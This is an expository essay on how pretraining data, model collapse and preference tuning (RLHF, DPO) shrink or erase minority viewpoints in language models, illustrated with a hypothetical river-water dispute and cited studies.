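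All these audits count people, places and topics, not positions in a dispute. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) comes closer. It labeled about 300,000 documents from the pretraining data of OLMo 2, an open model, and found 4.2 percent left-leaning, 1.5 percent right-leaning and the rest neutral. In the example answers for fine-tuning, the shares were 1.5 and 0.12 percent, so the ratio of left to right rose from about 3:1 to 12:1. A left–right scale still misses most disputes within a tradition. These filters might also favor a minority position in a scholarly journal but exclude the same position in an angry pamphlet.

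### Due weight in reference works

Wikipedia's neutrality policy has editors cover significant views, including dissenting ones, "in proportion to the prominence of each viewpoint" in reliable published sources. They leave out the views of tiny minorities, except perhaps in articles devoted to those views. The article on the Earth, for instance, does not present the flat-Earth view as one side of a debate.

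The policy prevents false balance, but it weights a view by its share of reliable sources, not by the share of people who hold it. If 5 percent of the villagers hold the downstream view but write only 1 percent of the books about the covenant, the view is due 1 percent of the article, which is half a sentence in an article of fifty sentences. Editors will write one sentence or none, and one sentence can hardly explain why the covenant makes the upstream villages' title conditional.

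Wikipedia also affects which other pages enter a corpus, because developers use it as an example of good writing when they build quality filters. These filters score pages on vocabulary and topic, not balance, but they can still put a movement at a disadvantage if its members don't write like encyclopedists.

### When models write the next corpus

Machine-written text was in web collections before chatbots were common. The largest source in C4 was Google's patent site, which uses software to translate foreign patents into English. Chatbots have since made such text far cheaper to produce.

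In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text the previous one had generated. The models got worse with each generation, and rare content disappeared first. The researchers called this model collapse.

Chance alone can cause it. Suppose a model has learned the three drought views in the right proportions and writes n essays, each defending one view, and a second model learns only from these essays. A view with share p is missing from all of them with probability

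(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

If np, the expected number of essays defending the view, is ten, the probability that no essay defends it is about 0.005 percent. If np is one, the probability is about 37 percent. A view that no essay defends cannot return, because every later model learns only from its predecessor. A huge corpus does little to protect a view that appears in only a few of its texts.

If the models copy proportions without bias, each view is as likely to gain as to lose in any generation, but overall disagreement still declines. With n essays per generation, the chance that two random essays disagree starts at 0.445 and is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each generation. When n is 100, it halves in about 69 generations. Eventually only one view remains, and the chance that it is the downstream view is 5 percent.

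Biased copying works much faster. Lowering a model's sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds between one-token answers. That would turn shares of 70, 25 and 5 percent into about 88, 11 and 0.5 percent in one generation.

Keeping the original human text in the training data can prevent model collapse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two ways of training each new generation of models. One replaced the earlier data with the previous generation's output, and the other added that output to the earlier data. In a simple, exactly solved statistical model, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations when data was replaced, but never exceeded π²/6 (about 1.64) times its initial value when data accumulated. In experiments, language models also collapsed when data was replaced but not when it accumulated.

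A limit on average error does not guarantee that a small minority keeps its share. Suppose a fraction h of each new corpus is human text in which the view has share p, and models express the view at only a fraction f of its rate in the corpus they learned from. The view's share then settles at

hp / (1 − (1 − h)f).

If p is 5 percent and f is one half, the downstream view's share is 3.3 percent when half of each corpus is human text, 0.9 percent when a tenth is, and zero when none is. Human text keeps the view from vanishing, as long as it contains the view. A quality filter that selects text resembling GPT-4 conversations could unintentionally lower h, the human share of the corpus. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that variety among models also limits the damage.

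Generated text can narrow even without retraining. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had three copies of a model talk to one another for 1,000 rounds without an assigned topic, and repeated this with five models. The models' vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning of what they wrote stayed close to where it started. Reddit discussions on matched topics ranged more widely. The researchers tried 13 remedies, including higher temperatures, mixed groups of models and training for diversity, and none reliably helped. They measured meaning by the similarity of whole passages, so the results do not show which positions disappeared. The results do suggest that conversations between models would add little variety to a training corpus.

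### Are people's writing and available claims narrowing?

People who write with a chatbot's help may also pass on its writing patterns. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, review studies in which models polished Reddit posts, news articles, academic abstracts and personal essays. The polished texts became more alike in complexity, and their authors' politics, personality, gender and age became harder to predict. An earlier version, by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), also cites evidence that style is becoming less varied on Reddit and in peer-reviewed journals. They warn of a feedback loop in which such writing becomes training data for later models.

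Most of this evidence concerns style, so two people who polish opposing opinions with the same chatbot may still disagree as much as before. But if dissenters' writing no longer shows who they are, readers lose part of what Rabbi Judah wanted the record to preserve.

The political scientist Andrew Peterson uses the term "knowledge collapse" for a broader danger, in which people increasingly get their knowledge through a narrow subset of views. Unlike in model collapse, the rare material may still exist in libraries or on obscure websites after people have stopped looking for it.

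Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested whether the range of claims that models make is shrinking. They gave 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics. Software split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. The researchers measured diversity as the exponential of the entropy across these groups, which gives the effective number of equally common claims.

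The variety of claims rose over time in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen, which is evidence against a steady narrowing. But every model still offered less variety than the top 40 Google results for the same topic. The search results contained an effective 3,110 claims per topic, 18.7 percent more than the 2,621 from GPT-5, the most varied model. Small models were more varied than large ones. For five of eight countries, answers in English about local people and events drew more on the English Wikipedia than on the local-language one.

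These figures count distinct claims of any kind, including undisputed details, so a higher number does not necessarily mean more dissent. The researchers also chose only topics with a reasonably developed Wikipedia article, which excluded the most obscure topics.

Models gave substantially more varied answers when they were given search results, and the gain tended to be larger for countries whose search results were more varied. Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit could disappear if AI-generated pages come to dominate search results.

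## What pretraining does with minority views

Pretraining reduces the sum of −log p over all tokens in the corpus, including those in dissenting texts. This sum gives no extra weight to a view because the majority holds it, so a model that minimized it perfectly would express every view as often as the corpus does. Real models fall short of this, mostly on rare material.

### Why the best predictor keeps every voice

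Suppose the corpus answers the question about the river, how much water an upstream village may keep in a drought, in the villagers' own proportions of 70, 25 and 5 percent. Call these shares pᵢ, and call the probabilities that a model gives the three answers qᵢ. The model's average loss, known as cross-entropy, is

−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The first term on the right is the entropy of the corpus, about 0.75, which no model can change. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between corpus and model. Since log x is never greater than x − 1,

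Σ pᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ (qᵢ / pᵢ − 1) = Σ qᵢ − 1 ≤ 0.

The divergence is this first sum with its sign reversed, so it is never negative. It is zero only when every qᵢ equals pᵢ, so the model with the lowest loss gives each view exactly its share. The same holds for longer texts. The probability of a sermon is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so a model that assigns the right probability to every next token also assigns the right frequency to such sermons.

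Other ways of answering have a higher loss:

| Model | Probability of each view (%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 70, 25, 5 | 0.75 |
| Downstream view almost omitted | 73.6, 26.3, 0.1 | 0.89 |
| Majority view almost always | 98, 1, 1 | 1.40 |
| Compromise 97 percent of the time | 2.1, 0.75, 0.15 | 4.25 |

The compromise does worst because it puts 97 percent of the probability on an answer that no text in the corpus gives, and being close to several answers does not lower the cross-entropy. Averaging would be the best strategy if a program had to name one percentage and its error were the average squared distance from the villagers' answers. The best answer would then be 82.5.

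A model that gave the downstream view no probability would have an infinite loss. Moving 5 percent of the probability to the water auction, which nobody supports, would add only about 0.05 to the loss. Pretraining therefore penalizes a model more for leaving out a view that people hold than for adding one that nobody holds.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as density estimation and notes that a base model would need a prohibitive amount of data to match its training distribution exactly. Skobelev and colleagues proved that the collision probability, the chance that two random answers match, differs between model and population by at most the square root of the KL divergence. A divergence of 0.0025 therefore keeps the two probabilities within 0.05. But this guarantee covers overall variety and does little to protect any single rare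 view. A model could cut a view from 0.1 percent of answers to 0.01 percent, keep the others in proportion, and have a divergence of only 0.0014.

### How an opening phrase changes the odds

The proportions in this result are conditional on the text that comes before. Suppose the downstream preachers often begin with "Hear me, you who drink first", and that this phrase is 20 times as likely in their writing as in everyone else's. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by that ratio:

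(5 / 95) × 20 = 100 / 95, or about 51 percent.

An ideal model that reads the phrase should therefore continue with the downstream view about half the time. A second, independent phrase that was equally distinctive would raise that to about 95 percent. But if official phrases such as "drought allocation plan" are five times as common in other people's writing as in the minority's, a prompt that contains one of those instead would lower the probability of the downstream view to about 1 percent.

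A base model has learned how different people tend to write and what they tend to say next, so it has no single opinion about the river. A critic who already speaks the minority's language can draw out the minority's views. Someone who has never heard a downstream sermon will probably ask in the language of officials or newspapers, and will mostly get the views of people who write that way.

### What a model of limited size leaves out

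Unlike an ideal model, a real one has a fixed number of parameters and can't store everything. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compares training to packing a knapsack, where a model lowers its loss most by storing whatever reduces loss most per unit of space. Suppose that learning a rare sermon reduces loss by 100 units, but the sermon appears in only one document in a million. The average reduction is 0.0001 per document. Learning a grammatical habit that reduces loss by 0.01 in every document lowers the average a hundred times as much.

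Gu and colleagues invented biographies, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed them with educational web pages. Models with 70 million parameters memorized almost nothing when biographies made up 10 to 25 percent of the mixture, and accuracy rose steadily only above 30 percent. Longer training barely helped, and at 20 percent, accuracy stayed near zero even after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. A model with 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies to learn memorized almost nothing when they made up 30 percent of the mixture, but reached 80 percent accuracy when they made up 40 percent.

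No dissenting literature makes up a third of a corpus, but the threshold falls as models grow, and commercial models are far larger than these. A more useful finding from Gu and colleagues is that it helped to discard some biographies at random, because the rest then appeared more often, and to rewrite biographies more compactly. This suggests that a minority whose members constantly quote a few short texts may fare better than one that writes the same amount in one-off essays.

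Biographies are also harder to learn than most dissent. A person's name doesn't help predict their birth date, whereas the downstream argument starts from a covenant that the majority also recites. A model that has learned the covenant from majority texts needs to learn only the last step of the argument. This gives internal dissent an advantage over a wholly foreign doctrine, though perhaps not complete protection. Gu and colleagues saw similar jumps when the rare material was a skill, calculating the slope between two points.

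### Rare opinions and the people who held them

Who held an opinion, like someone's birthday, often follows no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 percent of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), found no such statistical reason for errors on facts that appear more than once, or on systematic facts such as arithmetic. Both results assume a well-calibrated model, which pretraining tends to produce.

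A base model could therefore reproduce an overruled opinion from a text like the Mishnah correctly but credit it to the wrong sage. Rabbi Judah's use of the record depends on the correct name, which a reader cannot work out from anything else.

Studies of real corpora mostly confirm that frequency matters. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models recalled frequent facts more reliably in every language it examined, a pattern that appeared early in training and strengthened. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) includes historical and cultural facts with little online presence in the material at risk, and reports that learning rare facts often takes disproportionately more data.

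However, how often a view appears in the training data doesn't by itself determine whether a model learns it. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a one-billion-parameter model at intervals during pretraining. Between tests, the model learned some facts that had appeared only one to ten times and forgot some that had appeared more than a thousand times. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different designs and sizes trained on the same data. Most did about equally well on frequent facts but differed notably on rare ones. Of two models trained on the same corpus, then, only one might learn a minority's position. These experiments tested facts with a single right answer, so they are only indirect evidence about how models learn arguments.

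### The web's proportions and the critics' words

Even a perfect learner would reproduce the proportions of the corpus, which may differ from those of the tradition. In the earlier example, losses on the way to the corpus cut the downstream view's share from 5 percent to about 1.2 percent. The preacher's opening phrase would then raise it to about 20 percent instead of 51.

A corpus may also contain a view mainly in its opponents' words. Suppose that nine in ten passages stating the downstream view come from upstream writers who then refute it. Given a neutral statement of the view, an ideal model will continue with a refutation nine times in ten. Opening with a phrase from the minority's own writing can change that proportion, but only if some of that writing survives, and almost none of the Carvakas' writing does.

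Modern movements can face the same problem. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) cites research finding that news outlets tended to ignore peaceful protest activity and focus on dramatic or violent events, nearly always critically. A model trained on those reports would learn that the protest happened and what its critics thought of it, but perhaps not what the protesters argued.

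### Base models compared with opinion surveys

Researchers can use surveys to check a model's spread of opinion against people's. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about economic opinions that the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2019. The base models continued an interview in which the participant had sometimes already mentioned a party, ideology, income or religion. The post-trained models were told to play such a participant. All the models answered in free text, and another language model sorted the replies into Pew's four options.

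The table gives the average total variation distance from the survey (lower is better) and the size of the differences between groups relative to the real differences.

| Model | Distance, base | Distance, post-trained | Group differences, base | Group differences, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.69 | 2.24 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.66 | 2.01 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.70 | 2.06 |

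The base models came closer to the survey in every comparison. They also better captured which groups were close together and which were far apart, although they shrank the differences. If the true gap between two groups were 40 percentage points, a base model would show a gap of roughly 28 points and its post-trained version about 80. The Bayes calculation suggests one possible cause of the shrinkage, which is that a single remark about someone's party is weak evidence of their other views. When it is unclear who is speaking, the model's answers will mix in other people's views.

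The base models outperform post-trained models more clearly than they outperform guessing. Giving each of the four options 25 percent every time would produce a distance of 0.271, and the base models did better than that in only 11 of 21 comparisons. On a measure that gives credit for near misses on an ordered scale, they did better in 20 of 21. So base models put their answers in roughly the right part of the scale without getting the shares right. The questions also concern politics in a country that produces an enormous amount of text about its politics, which makes them an easier test than questions about a small religious school would be.

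*SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests of how well models simulate people, found that base models were generally more accurate on questions that divide people, and instruction-tuned models on questions where people agree. The base models' advantage is relevant to disputes that split a community in half, but it may not extend to a view held by one member in a hundred, since a question with 99 percent agreement counts as consensus. Part of the pattern may also be an artifact, because a model that spreads its answers too evenly will look accurate wherever people are evenly divided.

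Base models follow proportions only roughly, even when a prompt states them outright. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to choose repeatedly among options with given probabilities. Base models from three families had an average distance of about 0.2 from the targets, against 0.34 to 0.54 for their instruction-tuned versions. Two of the targets had five unequal options, and no base model matched either of them. One of these two targets gave three options 10 percent each. Further pretraining does not seem to narrow a model's choices. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of additional tokens, mostly for programming, came slightly closer to the targets than the original, at 0.17 against 0.20.

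### Models that vary too much

Errors in learning can make a model's output more varied than its training language, or less. Skobelev and colleagues invented an artificial language with exactly known probabilities and pretrained small models on samples of it, 100 models at each of 100 sample sizes. With the smallest samples, the models' output was more varied than the language. An untrained network spreads its probability widely, and these models had not yet learned which tokens were common. With most of the larger samples, the output was less varied than the language.

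Part of the explanation is that collision probability is a sum of squares, so random errors that favour different tokens in different places raise it on average, which makes a model look too narrow. If the model also gives common tokens too little probability to begin with, that lowers collision probability, and the net effect depends on the model and the data.

Skobelev and colleagues compared the answers of four small instruction-tuned models with human answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did, while the fourth was close to the human level. When the same models wrote computer programs, two produced more varied work than human programmers and two produced less. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human survey answers, all four models came within 10 percent of the human level on every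 survey.

Too much variety can also hurt a critic. If a model gives the downstream view 20 percent of the time, users may mistake a small minority for a large faction. If the extra probability goes to positions nobody holds, users may accuse the villagers of abandoning a principle the tradition never had.

### When GPT-3 summarized dissenting texts

Surveys show what a base model produces when given only a question. In 2021, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues gave an early, largely untuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3 the dissenting text itself. They asked it to summarize laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries, as they describe in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026).

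One passage came from *The Second Sex*, in which the French philosopher Simone de Beauvoir mocks the average Western man's ideal of a woman who resists him intelligently and then gives in. Six of nine summaries changed the passage's values, and one turned it into dating advice that women find nice men boring and dangerous men attractive. Another passage came from a speech on refugees by Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, who appealed to the principles of Germany's constitution. Ten of 20 summaries changed her meaning, including one that was in favor of limits on immigration. Four of six summaries of Australia's gun law kept its values reasonably well, but one included a warning that the government would confiscate readers' firearms.

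De Beauvoir's case is the most relevant to internal criticism because the summary replaced her criticism with the attitude she was criticizing. The Bayes calculation implies that the full text of her passage should have made her view far more likely than the clichés. Perhaps the model had not learned to recognize irony, or perhaps the prompt made the clichés more likely. Half of the English requests used "TL;DR", short for "too long; didn't read", which often introduces a blunt comment on a web forum.

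The researchers chose their examples to illustrate the problem and ran each only a few times, so the numbers are not failure rates. They used a temperature of 0.3, which makes likely tokens even likelier. If two tokens have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, the model picks the likelier one about 79 percent of the time at that temperature. Some of the drift may therefore have come from the sampling. OpenAI changed the model during the study and has long since replaced it.

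Texts from the United Nations and UNESCO, its cultural agency, kept their values better. Johnson and colleagues suggest that wording negotiated by many countries is harder to distort. If so, a base model may summarize a tradition's agreed statements more faithfully than the tradition's sharpest self-criticism.

### One moral outlook or many across languages

If a model infers from a prompt's wording who is probably writing, the prompt's language should matter too. A question in Indonesian ought to bring out views common in Indonesian text. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini how far acts such as divorce, tax evasion and political violence can be justified. They took the questions from two international values surveys and put them in the languages that the surveys had used in each country.

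The model's answers differed considerably between languages, so it did not simply translate one set of opinions. But its answers matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. It also understated the moral differences between Western and non-Western countries, while slightly exaggerating those within each group.

The effect also depended on the subject. The model condemned tax evasion and bribery about as strongly in one language as in another, and more strongly than people do. On questions such as abortion and euthanasia, its answers clustered around those typical of rich Western democracies. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's did.

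GPT-4o mini is a tuned model, so this study cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of tuning. Vicario and colleagues also averaged ten answers for each question and language. Their results describe differences between countries, and the model could match a country's average without reproducing the views of that country's dissenters.

### Do large corpora encode the dominant view?

In an influential early paper, Bender and colleagues argued that internet access, harassment on large platforms, the way crawlers follow links and developers' filters all favour people who are already heard. For example, some older people in the United States and Britain discuss age discrimination on small blogs, which crawlers are less likely to find because few other sites link to them. Bender and colleagues concluded that at each step "current practice privileges the hegemonic viewpoint", and that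 a larger corpus does not fix this.

The cross-entropy result implies that a model that learns perfectly from a skewed corpus reproduces the skew. Collecting a hundred times as much text in the same way would not change the downstream view's share of the corpus or an ideal model's default answers.

The larger corpus would still contain a hundred times as many statements of the view, and a larger model would have more room to store them. Size can therefore make a rare view available to users whose prompts point toward it, though not to users who ask a plain question.

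Bender and colleagues also warned that models amplify the biases in their data. Pretraining is not designed to do this, since a view that makes up 1.2 percent of the training text would make up 1.2 percent of an ideal model's output. Amplification has to come from something else, such as limited capacity, a low sampling temperature or later tuning. In the comparison with Pew's survey, for example, base models shrank the differences between groups, while their post-trained versions roughly doubled them.

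Web text can also overrepresent minority views. Bender and colleagues say that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in English training data than in the population. In a religious tradition, a small faction of hardliners or reformers who post every day could outweigh thousands of members who never argue online. The data overrepresents people whose writing is published and copied, and only some of them hold the dominant view.

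Bender and colleagues also describe "value-lock", a problem that better sampling of existing text would not solve. Social movements change what words mean, as the radicals did with "equality", but a model trained on a fixed collection may reproduce the older meanings. Suppose a new reading of the covenant appears in the last year of a twenty-year corpus and accounts for half of that year's writing on the subject. If every year contributes the same amount of text on the subject, the new reading makes up 2.5 percent of the total. A user who uses the movement's vocabulary can make the new reading more likely in the model's answers, as the preacher's opening phrase did, but someone who asks in the older language will mostly get the older reading.

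## How preference tuning turns a majority into a near-certainty

Pretraining pushes a model to match the proportions in its corpus, while preference tuning favors whichever answers raters score highest. With the settings developers commonly use, a view that 60 percent of raters prefer would appear in about 98 percent of the model's answers after ideal preference tuning.

### From comparisons to scores

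Developers first ask raters to compare pairs of answers. Suppose answer A says an upstream village in the river valley may keep all the water in a drought, answer B says it may not, and 60 percent of raters prefer A.

The developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y). They usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for ranking competitors by the results of their contests. It sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

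e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

A 60–40 split means that e^(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so the two scores differ by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At this stage, anyone could still work out the split from the scores.

The loss happens in the next step, when the developers adjust the language model to maximize

average score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π stands for the tuned model's probabilities, π₀ for those of the model it started from, and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. To find the best π, define

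π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to maximize then equals β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Tuning cannot change Z, and the divergence is smallest when π matches π*, so the best possible model is π* itself. In other words, tuning multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what this means for two competing answers. If a share p of raters prefers A, tuning multiplies the odds of A against B by

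(p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

They give the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.1, a 60 percent majority for answer A multiplies the odds of A by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so a model that started evenly divided gives A about 98 percent of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other majorities, also from an even start.

| Raters who prefer A | Probability of A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
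| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

DPO, which skips the reward model, has the same optimum. It treats β times the change in an answer's log-probability as that answer's score. A 60 percent preference for A therefore requires β times the change in the log-odds to equal ln 1.5. When β is 0.1, the log-odds must rise by ten times ln 1.5, which again multiplies the odds by 58.

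Some papers define β the other way round. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) weights the penalty by 1/β, so a larger β means stronger tuning. A β of 10 there corresponds to 0.1 here.

### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a tuned model virtually disregards minority preferences. They point out that without a KL penalty, even a 51–49 split among raters would produce a model that always gives the majority's answer.

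Xiao and colleagues show that the problem remains even with a perfect reward model, because the penalty pulls the tuned model toward a starting model with its own leanings. Other researchers had blamed such results on reward models that fit human preferences badly. Suppose a base model's answers about the river and the raters' first choices both match the villagers' split of 70, 25 and 5 percent. Even with β at 1, the majority's lead counts twice, once in the starting probabilities and once in the scores. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters exactly, the shares become 88, 11 and 0.5 percent. With β at 0.1, the model would give the half-share view about once for every 83,000 majority answers, and the downstream view about once for every four trillion.

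These figures describe an optimum that real training does not reach. Developers often stop early, and a reward model scores the whole answer, including its clarity and length as well as the position it takes. Xiao and colleagues reply that stopping early only keeps a model some distance from a biased target. They propose a penalty that would preserve the proportions in the raters' preferences, and Slocum and colleagues propose a different one with the same aim.

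Developers have a good reason to keep β small, however. Suppose 95 percent of raters prefer a clear answer to a garbled one. If the model starts out equally likely to give either, a β of 1 would leave it giving the garbled answer 5 percent of the time, while a β of 0.1 would all but eliminate it. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37 percent of comparisons in one widely used collection, and that much of this disagreement is thought to be random error. Where it is, exaggerating the majority preference cancels out individual mistakes, as a vote does. But a small β would suppress the minority answer just as much if the 5 percent chose it because they remember the covenant, rather than through carelessness.

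The same arithmetic affects choices nobody cares much about. If 52 percent of raters prefer one of two synonyms, tuning with a β of 0.01 multiplies that synonym's odds by about 3,000. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-tuned model for short stories about a doctor and a relative, it often gave the doctor the same name.

### How a compromise can win

Tuning does not always concentrate on the majority's favourite answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count if it has enough comparisons and can score each answer separately. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative, which favours answers that few people dislike.

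Suppose raters compare three answers about the river. Fifty-two percent rank a blunt defence of the majority view first, a hedged answer second and a rambling one last. The other 48 percent rank the hedged answer first, the rambling one second and the blunt one last. The blunt answer beats each of its rivals 52 percent of the time. The hedged answer beats the blunt one 48 percent of the time but always beats the rambling one, so its average win rate is 74 percent and it gets the highest score. With β at 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of the model giving the hedged answer rather than the blunt one by more than 700, although most raters prefer the blunt one.

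If the developers had left out the rambling answer, the blunt one would have won. The result depends partly on which answers the developers happen to sample. Halpern and colleagues raise a related concern that language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and that adding more of them to the comparisons can change the scores of all the answers.

In this example, tuning averages the positions into a compromise and collapses the output, so the model gives that compromise almost every time. A critic would lose the majority's actual position as well as the minority's.

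Halpern and colleagues also report that many prominent developers take a majority vote among raters before fitting the reward model, which discards the size of the majority. If three raters judge each pair and each has a 60 percent chance of preferring A, then A wins the vote 64.8 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, that raises the multiplier from 58 to about 450.

### Raters prefer familiar text

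Raters seem to judge answers by how familiar the text sounds as well as by its content. Skobelev and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Jiayi Zhang and colleagues, which found that raters tend to prefer answers to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Zhang's group calls this typicality bias. Collecting more comparisons does not remove it, because the extra comparisons contain the same bias.

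A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose raters have no opinion about the river, but each answer's score includes a bonus of 0.1 times the logarithm of its starting probability. If the majority answer starts at 70 percent and the downstream answer at 5 percent, their bonuses differ by about 0.26, and raters would choose the majority answer only 57 percent of the time. But with β at 0.1, the bonus has the effect of squaring the starting probabilities, which again cuts the downstream view to 0.5 percent.

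The small penalty exaggerates whatever preferences the raters express, even if the raters represent the tradition perfectly, whereas typicality bias changes the preferences that developers record. Typicality bias applies to wording as well as positions, so a downstream preacher might escape much of it by writing like a newspaper columnist instead of in the movement's own idiom.

Zhang's group proposed a remedy called verbalized sampling. Users ask for several answers along with a probability for each, then choose among them at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents this as a way around mode collapse that requires no further training. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found it about as good as, or worse than, asking a model for all the answers it could think of. On one set of simple questions with up to 100 answers each,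 adding the probabilities raised coverage from 92.4 to 93.8 percent for a small Llama model and lowered it from 92.8 to 87.2 percent for GPT-4o.

### When raters accept more than one answer

Raters choose the better of two answers, and their choice doesn't show whether they find both acceptable. If 60 percent choose A, the other 40 percent may think A is wrong, or they may like both answers and slightly prefer B. The reward model scores A above B by the same amount in either case. With β at 0.1, even a 55–45 split between two answers that everybody accepts would become 88–12.

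Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tried to measure how often this matters. They asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge answers to 107 prompts based on local online discussions. For each prompt, three participants marked three answers, each written by a different language model, as acceptable or not. For 85 of the prompts, or 79 percent, at least two of the three answers were each acceptable to two or more participants. A method that keeps only one answer per prompt would discard the other acceptable ones.

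One of their examples is the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, while Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. Someone from Sabah may have good reason to give the later date. A model trained to give only 1957 would leave out a regional reading of the nation's history.

But the 79 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65 percent. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of the prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority approval. The result may therefore mainly reflect how readily participants accepted answers.

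Chua and colleagues also found that the first answer, labeled A, won 57 prompts when they counted only one winner per prompt, against 36 for B and 14 for C. When they counted every answer with majority approval, the totals were nearly even, at 79, 80 and 73. A's lead could also be an artifact of how ties were broken. With only three participants per prompt, ties are common, and if they went to the earlier letter, random judgments would give A about 56 wins. The participants' written explanations are better evidence that people accepted answers for coherent local reasons. The researchers did not train a model on the judgments, so they did not test how much tuning would amplify the effect.

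The choice of raters matters even more when groups disagree. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey that asked young Malaysians whether to keep the special privileges of the Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and indigenous peoples. Nationally, 49 percent wanted to keep them and 48 percent wanted equal treatment. But 73 percent of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65 percent of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment. If one developer hired only Malay raters and another hired only East Malaysians, and the rest of each group favored the opposite answer, the two models would learn opposite answers. With β at 0.1 and both models starting evenly split, each would become more than 99 percent certain of its answer.

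### Where variety falls during post-training

The formula predicts that preference tuning sharply reduces variety, but it applies only to that stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured variety after each stage of post-training in Olmo 3, an open family of models. The study compared 13 versions with seven billion parameters each, including the base model and three lines of models developed from it.

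Developers trained the Think line to write out its reasoning before answering. They first fine-tuned it on about 2.3 million example answers written by two other models, then applied DPO, and finally used reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check. The Instruct line went through the same three stages but with examples from a wider range of sources. For the RL-Zero line, they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

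Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt and used software to estimate how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Line | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
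| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

DPO, the only stage that used preference comparisons, accounted for about a third of the loss in the Instruct line and very little in the Think line. So preference tuning is not the only cause of narrowing, and in these models it was not the largest.

Fine-tuning on examples uses the same loss function as pretraining, so it teaches a model to match the variety of its examples and does not favour a majority by design. But two teacher models provide little variety. The Instruct line supports this explanation. Its developers started from the fine-tuned Think model, and training on broader examples restored a median of 40 percent of the lost diversity. DPO then removed much of the restored diversity.

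The effects of DPO also depend on earlier training. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model's answers are already alike, the preferred and rejected answers in each comparison are alike too, so DPO has little to change. A developer who measured only the DPO stage of the Think line might wrongly conclude that preference tuning is harmless.

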